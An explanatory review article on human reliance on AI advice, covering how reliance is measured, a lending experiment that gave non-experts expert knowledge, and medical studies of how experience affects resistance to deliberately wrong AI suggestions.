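# Domain knowledge and reliance on incorrect AI assistants

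## What does it mean to rely on an AI assistant well?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the decision. A radiologist may read a chest X-ray alongside a program's estimate of what it shows, or an investor may choose among loans that an algorithm has already scored. Researchers and policymakers have often argued for keeping a person in such decisions as a safeguard. That argument depends on people being able to correct the AI's errors, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, but experiments show that people often cannot.

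Knowing the subject might help people rely on an AI assistant well. Domain knowledge is knowledge of what the decision is about, such as lending or mammography, rather than of how the AI works. Someone who has it can judge the case without the AI and check the advice against that judgment. Whether this protects people from bad advice in practice, and what the drawbacks are, is hard to establish, partly because researchers measure both knowledge and reliance in ways that aren't equivalent.

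### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a kind of experiment that psychologists first used to study advice between people. In this set-up, which they call a judge-advisor system, the advisor offers an opinion and the judge makes the decision, with the freedom to ignore the advice. In the AI version, the AI is the advisor.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ran a typical experiment on reliance. They asked 200 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers knew the right answers because crowd-workers had written the fake reviews for an earlier research project. For each review, participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. They then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their own. After sixteen reviews, they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

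Half the participants saw the advice along with an explanation of why the AI gave its answer. The explanation highlighted the words that had pushed the AI towards "genuine" or "fake". Explainable AI is the field that produces such explanations.

The AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but Schemmer and colleagues picked the sixteen reviews in the study so that it was wrong on eight of them, since they needed errors to study how people respond to them. The participants therefore had a much worse adviser than the same program would have been in ordinary use, which matters when interpreting results like these.

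Some experiments skip the first judgement and show participants the AI's advice from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this version because many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI gives advice, and because people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. The two-step version is still more common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, of which 20 asked for a first judgement and four showed the advice at once, with some studies running both versions.

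The first judgement helps researchers tell whether the AI's advice influenced the final answer or just happened to match it. If a participant had already answered "fake" before seeing the AI's advice of "fake", a final answer of "fake" is no evidence that the AI persuaded them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore look only at cases in which the advice contradicts the participant's first judgement.

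### Trust and reliance

The distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour goes back to *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work still draws on. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. They can observe reliance directly by checking whether the person's final decision follows the advice.

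Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust an adviser but follows the advice anyway, having concluded that it is still the best option available. Reliance also depends on self-confidence and the perceived risk of the decision, and trust ratings track it only loosely. A finding that experts trust an AI less therefore does not show that they follow it less.

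Calibrated reliance, which many papers call appropriate reliance, means following an AI assistant's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice. Lee and See describe an early case with simpler automation, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Under-reliance is rejecting correct advice and deciding wrongly as a result. Some paper-mill operators did something similar when they refused to use automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

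Researchers define over-reliance in different ways. Schemmer and colleagues count a case as over-reliance only if the person was initially right and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. Their reason is partly ethical. A physician who abandons a correct cancer diagnosis because of the AI's advice is in a different position from one who would have missed the cancer anyway. Schoeffer and colleagues define the term over a series of decisions, so people over-rely if the share of advice they follow is larger than the share that is correct. This definition is convenient, but it can hide large differences in accuracy. By their calculation, someone who follows 70% of the advice of a 70%-accurate AI may be correct in anywhere from 40% to 100% of cases, depending on which 70% they follow.

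### Why less reliance is not better reliance

It is tempting to read any fall in over-reliance as an improvement. For a task with two possible answers, simple bookkeeping shows why this can be a mistake. Let p be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its right advice that a person follows, and w the share of its wrong advice that the person follows. Then

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

The first term counts the decisions in which the AI was right and the person followed it. The second counts those in which the AI was wrong and the person rejected its answer. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same identity as correct adherence plus correct overriding. The identity is exact only when there are two options, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong one.

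Two hypothetical people make the same 100 decisions with an AI that gives the right advice on 80 of them. The first person follows 90% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, while the second follows 75% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
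| First person | 72 | 14 | 6 | 78 |
| Second person | 60 | 6 | 14 | 74 |
| Someone who always follows the AI | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

The second person follows the AI's wrong advice less than half as often as the first, but still makes more wrong decisions overall. Resisting the AI's advice makes the second person right on eight decisions that the first got wrong, but wrong on twelve that the first got right. Because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong, a moderate drop in accuracy when its advice is right outweighs a large improvement when its advice is wrong. If a study reported only the cases where the AI was wrong, the second person would appear to make better decisions.

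Schemmer and colleagues define reliance on an AI as appropriate only if the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Simply following the AI's advice doesn't meet this standard, because the person then does only as well as the AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

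The ranking also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right only half the time, as it was in the hotel-review experiment, the same habits would give the first person 60 correct decisions and the second between 72 and 73. At some accuracy between this one and the earlier one, the two people would do equally well. An experiment that includes extra AI errors in order to study them will therefore make sceptics look better than they would with the same AI in everyday use.

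The two people in the example differ in both discrimination and threshold. Discrimination is the ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and it appears as a gap between c and w. The second person discriminates better, with a gap of 45 percentage points compared with the first person's 20. The threshold is how readily a person follows the AI, whether it is right or wrong, and changing it moves c and w in the same direction. The second person's threshold is stricter, and they follow 66 of the 100 recommendations while the first person follows 86. With an AI this accurate, the harm from the stricter threshold outweighed the benefit of better discrimination.

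In experiments, people sometimes follow wrong AI advice almost as readily as right advice, or even more so. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to an experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2021, in which the AI was about 67% accurate. Their figures imply that people in one condition followed about 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. They overrode the AI on about 14% of decisions, and most of those overrides were mistakes. They were correct 61.5% of the time, less often than the AI alone.

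When discrimination is this poor, anything that makes people follow a better-than-chance AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they become no better at spotting errors. Accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether people are relying on the AI well. Mishra and colleagues recently showed how the threshold for accepting advice can move without a change in discrimination. In their study, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that assessed both the photographs and the specifications. People followed the advice more when the display showed that the two assessments agreed. But the experimenters had arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed, which meant that agreement could not help people decide which advice to accept.

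If people with more domain knowledge reject more wrong advice, they may be better at recognising it or just harder to persuade of anything. Distinguishing these explanations requires both c and w, and studies do not always report both.

### Three things that studies call expertise

Studies use the word "expert" as inconsistently as "reliance". They apply it to people with training or experience, to people who rate their own expertise highly, and sometimes to people who have read expert knowledge on a screen.

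Domain expertise ordinarily means domain knowledge that a person holds through training or experience. It can be narrow. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) describes work by Searston and Tangen in which fingerprint examiners were faster and more accurate than novices at matching fingerprints, but behaved just like novices with upside-down faces. The amount of training that counts as expertise varies considerably. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), one year of university coursework in entomology was enough to put a participant in the experienced group.

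Comparing real experts with novices is the most direct way to learn how experts behave with an AI. However, it gives only weak evidence that expertise causes a difference in reliance, because researchers can't randomly assign people to become experts. Entomologists, for example, may also differ from novices in confidence, age or familiarity with computers, and any of these might explain the difference.

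Years of experience are also only a rough guide to how well a person will work with an AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied 140 radiologists diagnosing chest X-rays with and without AI help. The help improved some radiologists' estimates and worsened others'. None of three factors reliably predicted who would gain: years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging, or skill without the AI. The study measured changes in diagnostic error, not reliance on wrong advice specifically, and it did not compare radiologists with people who have no training.

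Most studies cannot make that comparison either. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that laypeople recruited online often stand in for the judges or radiologists who would make the decision in practice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices.

Perceived expertise is how expert people rate themselves, regardless of what they know. It is easy to measure and can show how people who see themselves as experts behave. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an experiment on investment decisions, the 88 participants who described themselves as advanced or expert investors moved less towards the AI's advice than the 152 who chose beginner or intermediate. Their ratings cannot establish whether they knew more about investing. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* warns that novices may overrate themselves and experts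 may underrate themselves. A person who is merely sure of their own judgement could also give the same rating and resist the AI just as firmly.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of 20 people doing data science, combines years of experience, self-rated confidence, and how often people do such work with and without AI into a single expertise score. A high score could come from long practice, self-assurance, or partly from heavy use of AI. If high scorers trust AI, it is hard to tell which of these explains their trust.

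Supplied domain knowledge is expert knowledge that researchers show to a non-expert who is making a decision. *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022) reports the main example, a lending simulator in which non-experts invested money with an AI assistant's help. The researchers controlled who had access to knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified, including statements about why a factor matters to the decision. Such a statement differs from an explanation of the AI because it would be just as true if the AI had recommended the opposite.

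Because experimenters using this approach decide who sees the knowledge, they can test whether the information itself changes what people do, which a comparison of experts with novices cannot do cleanly. But participants only read a few sentences on a screen, whereas someone who has spent ten years approving loans has also seen many go bad and has probably formed firm opinions about which ones will.

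## What happened when non-experts were given domain knowledge in a lending experiment?

Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns of the University of Waterloo studied whether people with no expertise in lending would use an AI assistant differently if they could see some of what experts know. In their simulated peer-to-peer lending market, only some participants had access to the experts' knowledge. They published the study as *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* in 2022.

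Participants with access to domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported less trust in it, but their overall investing performance was no different from that of participants without access. Dikmen and Burns concluded that supplied domain knowledge could be a "powerful tool" for helping non-experts reach appropriate levels of trust and reliance. The lower reliance on wrong advice supports that conclusion, but the lack of a difference in performance weakens it.

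In peer-to-peer lending, people lend directly to strangers through a website. An investor typically sees the borrower's income, existing debts and repayment record, and the interest rate on offer. The investor earns the interest if the borrower repays, and can lose some or all of the money if not. This setting suits this kind of experiment because amateurs do invest this way, and a newcomer can read every figure in a loan application without knowing what it implies about the risk.

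### Turning expert knowledge into something a novice can use

The method behind this work appears in Dikmen's (2022) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which Burns supervised. Dikmen used work domain analysis to find where domain knowledge could improve AI systems' explanations, and later designed decision aids for investors based on domain knowledge.

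Work domain analysis is usually the first stage of cognitive work analysis, an engineering method that Jens Rasmussen developed for studying complex workplaces. *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms* (Obolonkova, 2025) gives nuclear power, naval operations and milk pasteurisation as examples of its use. The analyst first studies the system that people work in, including its purposes, governing principles and components, and later studies what particular workers do.

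This order has a practical advantage, because a list of instructions covers only the situations its writer thought of, whereas a description of how the system works can help in others too. In *Exploring Automated Trading*, another Waterloo thesis about finance, Li credits cognitive work analysis with helping designers make displays that remain effective in unanticipated situations. An AI assistant's mistake is often such a situation. Nobody can warn an investor which loan the assistant will misjudge, but an expert can explain what makes loans risky in general.

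The main product of a work domain analysis is an abstraction hierarchy, which describes the same system at five levels. Here is a simplified, hypothetical one for a peer-to-peer investor:

| Level | What it describes | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Why the system exists | Earn a return without unacceptable losses |
| Principles and priorities | What has to balance for the purpose to succeed | Interest earned against money lost to defaults |
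| General functions | What has to happen, whatever the means | Judge whether a borrower can repay; spread money across loans |
| Specific processes | How those functions work in practice | Compare debts with income; check past repayments |
| Objects | The particular things involved | A salary of $60,000, two late payments, a three-year loan |

The level above any entry explains why it matters, and the level below shows how it works in practice. A novice looking at a loan application sees mostly the bottom row, and can't tell from the application whether two late payments are trivial or alarming. Much of an experienced lender's knowledge is about how the levels connect, such as how closely past repayment predicts future repayment and how much extra interest would compensate for the risk.

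An AI explanation that lists the figures behind a loan's score is also close to the bottom row. It tells a novice investor that the borrower's debts lowered the score, but not why debts should matter or whether the assistant gave them too much weight. Domain knowledge might add that a borrower who already spends half their income on repayments could not easily cope with losing a job. The investor can then consider whether the assistant's recommendation makes sense for that loan.

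Dikmen showed some participants the domain knowledge on a separate display and built it into the AI assistant for others. A third group had no access to it.

### Two accounts of what is probably one experiment

Dikmen reports results from 60 participants in these three conditions. As in the journal paper, they invested with the help of an AI assistant, and those with access to domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. The two accounts differ on almost everything else:

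| | Journal paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Domain knowledge present or absent | Separate display, embedded in the assistant, or absent |
| Reliance when the AI was wrong | Lower with domain knowledge | Lower with domain knowledge |
| Performance | Overall investing performance unaffected | Better task performance with domain knowledge |
| Attitudes to the AI | Less trust with domain knowledge | Limited effect on perceptions |

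The two accounts probably describe the same experiment. They date from the same year and concern non-experts who made peer-to-peer investments with an AI assistant, and Burns was involved in both. Dikmen's summary of the thesis mentions only one investing experiment. The other study with a stated number of participants was about credit approval, and the interviews came from the investing experiment. But neither abstract states that the experiments are the same, and the conflicting results could come from a second experiment or a different set of participants.

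If there was only one experiment, both accounts could be accurate. "Task performance" might include the quality of individual decisions, which could improve without a detectable change in overall investment returns. "Perceptions" might cover several attitudes, of which only trust changed. The analyses may also have grouped participants differently, since the paper compares the presence of domain knowledge with its absence, while the thesis has two conditions in which it is present. These explanations are guesses, and they do not settle whether giving people domain knowledge made them better investors.

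Because the paper and the thesis overlap, it is safer to count them as one study when judging the evidence for the main finding. Counting them as two would suggest that researchers had found lower reliance on wrong advice twice.

Sixty people is a small sample for comparing three groups. If Dikmen split them equally, there were 20 in each. With groups of that size, a standard two-group test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more, which would put the average member of one group ahead of roughly four-fifths of the other. Combining the two groups that had domain knowledge and comparing them with the third would lower that threshold only to about 0.8. A moderate improvement in investing could easily go undetected in an experiment this small, so a finding of no effect on performance is weak evidence that there was none.

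### How people could reject more bad advice without investing better

Dikmen and Burns may have found no change in performance because their samples were small, or because participants also rejected more of the assistant's good advice. Their abstract describes reliance only for cases in which the assistant was wrong, and it omits the size of the effects and how often the assistant made mistakes.

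For decisions with two options, the formula in the previous section shows how large the offsetting loss would need to be. If the AI's accuracy p stays the same, then

change in accuracy = p × (change in c) − (1 − p) × (change in w)

where c is the share of right advice that people follow and w is the share of wrong advice that they follow. Suppose an assistant is right about 75% of loans, and supplied knowledge reduces w by 30 percentage points. If c stays the same, people make the correct decision 7.5 percentage points more often. But if c falls by just 10 points, the whole gain disappears, even though these people discriminate better than before.

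The lower trust ratings fit this possibility. Participants rated their trust in the assistant as a whole, and a person who trusts it less may be less willing to follow it even when it is right. But c may not have fallen. Participants might have noticed the assistant's errors and trusted it less, yet still followed its good recommendations. The trust ratings can't show which of these happened.

Investing also differs from classifying hotel reviews in that some mistakes cost far more than others. Suppose an investor lends $100 for a year at 10% interest, and the borrower repays either everything or nothing. Turning down a good loan costs the investor $10 in interest, while making a bad loan costs $100. An investor who avoids one bad loan can therefore turn down ten good ones and be no worse off. Real losses are usually smaller because borrowers tend to make some payments before they default,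 but the imbalance remains.

Because a bad loan loses much more than a good loan earns, scepticism can increase returns even when it lowers the share of correct decisions. The unchanged performance is therefore more surprising if the assistant's mistakes were recommendations of bad loans, since rejecting them should have saved participants a lot of money. If the assistant mainly steered people away from good loans, overruling it would have earned them only a little extra interest. The effect on returns would also be small if the assistant was seldom wrong, or if people who rejected a bad loan put their money into another bad one.

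There is some evidence that non-experts can selectively reject bad loan advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a pilot study in which 121 people recruited online, who were not required to have lending expertise, received AI recommendations about loans. They followed correct recommendations more often than wrong ones, even when the AI gave no explanation. Non-experts may therefore start with some ability to tell good recommendations from bad, perhaps because some bad ones are obvious to anyone.

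### What caused the change in reliance?

Dikmen and Burns controlled which participants had access to domain knowledge, so their experiment can support a causal claim about the effect of supplying it. If they assigned participants at random, as is normal in such experiments, the difference in reliance on wrong AI advice would be due to that access or to chance.

Besides domain knowledge, the treatment gave participants extra material to read. This may have led them to spend longer on each loan and so notice problems they would otherwise have missed. They may also have taken the material as a hint that they shouldn't simply accept the assistant's recommendations. A control group given text of the same length but no use to an investor would help separate these effects from the effect of the knowledge, but the conditions Dikmen describes do not include one.

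Encouraging people to evaluate AI recommendations critically can improve their decisions even when they already know the subject. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate decisions when researchers encouraged them to do this, without teaching them anything about lending.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), however, describes an experiment in which extra material did not improve performance overall. Participants judged whether a language model had correctly answered difficult questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an artificial language. Some received research guidelines, written by an AI, to help them investigate the answers. In the first wave, participants with the guidelines got fewer questions right than those without them, and also assigned lower probabilities to the correct answers.

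*Confirmation bias* suggests that the guidelines may not have improved people's judgements because they divided attention between people's own reasoning and the lines of research they had been told to pursue. It also suggests that the subjects may have been too specialised to master in the time available, even with guidance. The guidelines suggested what to look into, while participants in the lending experiment received knowledge that experts had identified as relevant to the decision. This difference could explain why the knowledge reduced reliance on wrong advice and the guidelines did not help, but the tasks differed in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

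Where the knowledge appears might also matter. People can use knowledge on a separate display as an independent standard for checking the assistant. If the knowledge is part of the assistant, they may assume the assistant understands lending and trust it more. Dikmen found some evidence of this in an earlier online study of 100 participants' views of an AI system for credit approval. Adding domain knowledge to the system's explanations improved their perceptions of it in some respects, although the context also mattered. In the investing experiment, by contrast, the paper reports that domain knowledge lowered trust. Comparing the separate and embedded versions would help test whether placement explains the difference, but the thesis abstract gives a single result for everyone who had access to the knowledge.

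Dikmen also interviewed participants from the investing experiment. They had different mental models of the AI, or ideas of what it was and how it worked, and used it in their decisions in different ways. Dikmen mapped these decision processes with decision ladders, which are diagrams of the steps between noticing a situation and acting on it, and which can show where people take shortcuts. One investor might assess a loan and then consult the assistant, while another might read the recommendation first and look only for a reason to reject it. The same domain knowledge could help the first investor form a judgement and give the second a reason to reject the recommendation, and an average for the whole group would not show this difference.

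Greater self-confidence might also explain the drop in reliance. Reading expert knowledge might make people feel more capable of judging a loan themselves, whether or not they had become more capable. But Dikmen and Burns list only trust, reliance and task performance as outcomes, so any claim that the knowledge worked by making participants more confident is an interpretation of the result. Confidence alone would tend to make people reject more of the assistant's advice, right or wrong, so data on how often they followed its correct advice would also help here.

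### From "had access to" to "possessed"

All of the participants were non-experts, and the two groups differed in what the experimenters let them see, but later researchers have sometimes described the result as a finding about people who already know the subject. For example, Jung, Jeon and Babon-Ayeng (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems*, write that lending participants who "possessed" relevant domain knowledge had more calibrated trust than those who lacked it. The lending study's abstract reports that the knowledge lowered trust, which would count as better calibration only if the participants without it had trusted the assistant too much.

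The lending experiment gives a bank some reason to try showing expert knowledge on the screen when customers use an AI adviser. Because the participants were non-experts who were given that knowledge, there is little reason to expect from their results that loan officers, who have their own, already resist the adviser's mistakes.

In a separate experiment by Jung and colleagues, 85 people used a chatbot to find ways to cut a household's energy use. The researchers grouped participants by their self-rated knowledge of building energy and self-rated skill with AI. Only one of 20 measures of how people worked with the chatbot and what they concluded differed significantly between the groups, and that difference reflected skill with AI rather than knowledge of energy. It could be a false positive, since 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one on average even if the groups did not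 differ. The study does not contradict the lending experiment, because it measured perceived expertise and did not test whether people followed wrong advice.

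## Do trained people resist wrong advice better than novices?

The investors in the lending experiment saw some of what experts know, but they had never worked as lenders. Several research teams have studied doctors, who have years of training, by showing them AI suggestions that the researchers knew to be wrong. More experienced doctors usually give more correct answers in these experiments than juniors or students, partly because they are better at the task to begin with. But even they make many more mistakes when the advice is wrong than when it is right.

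### Mammograms with planted errors

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what the radiologists believed was an AI system. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. A higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer, and doctors use it to decide what to do next. The researchers had set the suggestions in advance, with no working AI behind them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

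| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. The lead author, Thomas Dratsch, had expected wrong suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists. He said in the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) that he was surprised they also affected radiologists who averaged more than 15 years of experience.

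The inexperienced group followed 79.7% of the right suggestions, since rating a mammogram correctly in those cases meant giving the same rating as the AI. When the AI was wrong, an incorrect rating could match the AI's or be a different mistake, so the table shows only that the inexperienced followed at most about 80% of wrong suggestions and the very experienced at most about 55%. The inexperienced radiologists may therefore have followed wrong suggestions as often as right ones, while the very experienced clearly followed wrong ones less often.

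Almost all of the benefit came from the five very experienced radiologists. The moderately experienced group did only five percentage points better than the inexperienced group on the misleading cases, so resistance did not grow steadily with experience. The rough 95% intervals are 34% to 57% for the very experienced radiologists and 10% to 29% for the eleven inexperienced ones. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size, but five radiologists are weak evidence about senior radiologists in general.

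The direction of the error may matter too. In their abstract, Dratsch and colleagues report a difference between the experience groups only when the system suggested too high a category. The inexperienced leaned towards those suggestions most, with an average bias score of 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Accepting too high a category tends to lead to unnecessary tests for a healthy woman, while accepting one that is too low could mean a missed cancer.

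A larger gap in the design, which the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging pointed out, is that the radiologists never read these mammograms without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 misleading cases each group would have rated correctly unaided. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The senior radiologists' overall lead depends on that error rate. Based on the percentages in the table, the very experienced group was about 10 points ahead of the inexperienced group at the study's error rate of 30%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists responded to its suggestions in the same way, the lead would shrink to about 4 points.

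A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), does compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in the same 20 brain scans under both conditions. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 without AI to 14 with it, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

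The AI's false alarms in that study included an artery that splits and rejoins, and a harmless widening where a small vessel branches off. Both are normal variations that can look like aneurysms. A specialist who recognises them has a specific reason to dismiss the AI's mark, while a beginner sees only a bulge that the AI has marked. Domain knowledge probably helps most against this kind of error, because anyone who can read the image can see the evidence that the AI is wrong.

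When an AI overlooks something, the reader has no mark to check. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten people who read screening mammograms for Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The drop occurred among practising readers, but the experiment did not compare levels of experience.

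### Resisting the advice or knowing the answer

Without advice, an experienced doctor would get more cases right than a junior one. If experienced doctors are also right more often after bad advice, that may only reflect their higher accuracy to begin with, so it helps to look at how much the advice changed each group's answers.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

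The radiologists read X-rays better than the other doctors but did not resist bad advice better, since switching from good advice to bad lowered both groups' accuracy by about the same amount. Of the radiologists, 28% diagnosed both misleading cases correctly and 28% got both wrong, compared with 17% and 42% of the other doctors. On average, radiologists were correct in about 50% of the misleading cases and the other doctors in about 38%. Gaube and colleagues report that accurate advice improved radiologists' performance by 40% and the other doctors' by 38%. Read as percentage points, those figures put the two groups at about 90% and 75% when the advice was good. The radiologists therefore led by about 15 points with good advice and 13 with bad.

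Neither group diagnosed any cases without advice, so those drops reflect both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. The result still shows that a higher score on cases with misleading advice is weak evidence of resistance to the advice itself.

The radiologists rated inaccurate advice as lower in quality than accurate advice, and the difference was about two and a half times as large as in the other doctors' ratings. They also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, which the other doctors did not. But the label did not affect either group's diagnostic accuracy. Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis or that the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists really thought.

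Doctors needed specific knowledge to judge some of the misleading cases. On two X-rays where bad advice was especially damaging, they needed to know that abnormalities are often missed behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. A doctor who knew to look there could have found the evidence against the advice.

A Swedish experiment comes closer to separating participants' own skill from the AI's influence, because they first made every diagnosis alone. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 primary care doctors and medical students. Otitis media is inflammation of the middle ear. Participants had 30 seconds to classify each eardrum as normal, acutely infected, or holding fluid without acute infection. They then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with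 probabilities presented as an AI's. These favoured the right diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three.

Hedman and colleagues summarise the AI's influence with two ratios. One, which they call automation bias, covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It divides the number of times people ended up wrong by the number of times they stayed right. A ratio of 1 means people give up half of their correct answers when the AI contradicts them, and a higher ratio means they give up more.

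The other ratio, which they call detrimental algorithmic aversion, measures harmful rejection. It covers cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and divides the number of times people stayed wrong by the number of times they changed to the right answer. A lower value is better for both ratios. They are easier to read as percentages, which the table below adds:

| | Medical students | Up to 5 years' experience | 6–10 years | 11 years or more |
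|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alone, on images where the AI would be wrong | 35% | 40% | 42% | 56% |
| Correct on the same images with the AI | 17% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Automation-bias ratio | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of correct answers given up | 58% | 55% | 52% | 47% |
| Harmful-rejection ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Share of wrong answers kept despite right advice | 52% | 50% | 43% | 40% |

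Both ratios fall as experience rises. The senior doctors held on to fewer of their wrong answers, whereas if they had simply been more stubborn, they would have held on to more of their answers, both right and wrong. This pattern is some of the better evidence that experience helps people choose which advice to take.

The effect is modest, however. The most experienced physicians gave up nearly half of their correct answers when the AI disagreed, although Hedman and colleagues write that they "were not misled by incorrect AI suggestions", presumably because their ratio is below 1. Their accuracy on the three images fell by 20 points, more than any other group's, because they had more correct answers to lose. Measured by the share of correct answers they kept, they were the least affected group.

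Three images are also very few, and they were hard. Participants classified only 41% of them correctly without help. Some of the changes of mind probably had nothing to do with the AI. By the paper's counts, participants abandoned 9% of their correct first answers even when the AI agreed with them. The same counts imply that participants were correct on 78% of the images when the AI was right, but the paper reports 83%. This mismatch affects the harmful-rejection ratio, so the automation-bias ratio is safer to rely on.

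*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, also compared people's answers before and after they saw an AI's. When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and the whole sample's by 13.4. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the whole sample's by 4.8. Since the whole sample includes the students, the other participants must have lost less than 4.8 points, which is less than half the students' loss.

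### A striking result from ten decisions

The most striking difference between trained and untrained clinicians comes from one of the smallest experiments. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that reads a child's medical notes, highlights behaviour matching the official criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Eleven clinicians who had completed their medical training and ten who had not each judged four real cases, two of them with the program's help.

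When the program was wrong, the trainees never made the correct decision, while the trained clinicians did so 67% of the time. When it was right, the trainees were correct 69% of the time, compared with 56% for the clinicians. Leroy and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the groups in how the program's errors affected their decisions. They conclude that experience suppresses automation bias but may also lead clinicians to dismiss valid suggestions.

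The raw counts make this much less impressive. Trainees faced wrong suggestions in four decisions and trained clinicians in six, so the comparison is between none out of four and four out of six. If training made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 8% of the time. The trained clinicians' supposed excess scepticism amounts to nine correct decisions out of 16, compared with eleven for the trainees. The statistical test also treats all 42 decisions made with the program as independent, although each clinician made two of them.

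Only two children's cases included wrong suggestions. In one of them, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the program suggested that he did not. Anyone who noticed the sentence could reject the suggestion without any skill in diagnosing autism. The results agree with those of larger studies but add very little evidence.

### Where being a doctor was not enough

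If experienced doctors resist wrong advice because they can check it against what they know, medical training should offer little protection when there is nothing relevant to know. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments close to this situation, in which physicians used an invented drug to treat imaginary patients with an invented disease. They recruited the physicians online, 105 for the first experiment, with an average of 13 years of experience, and 118 for the second, with an average of 11.

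Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it.

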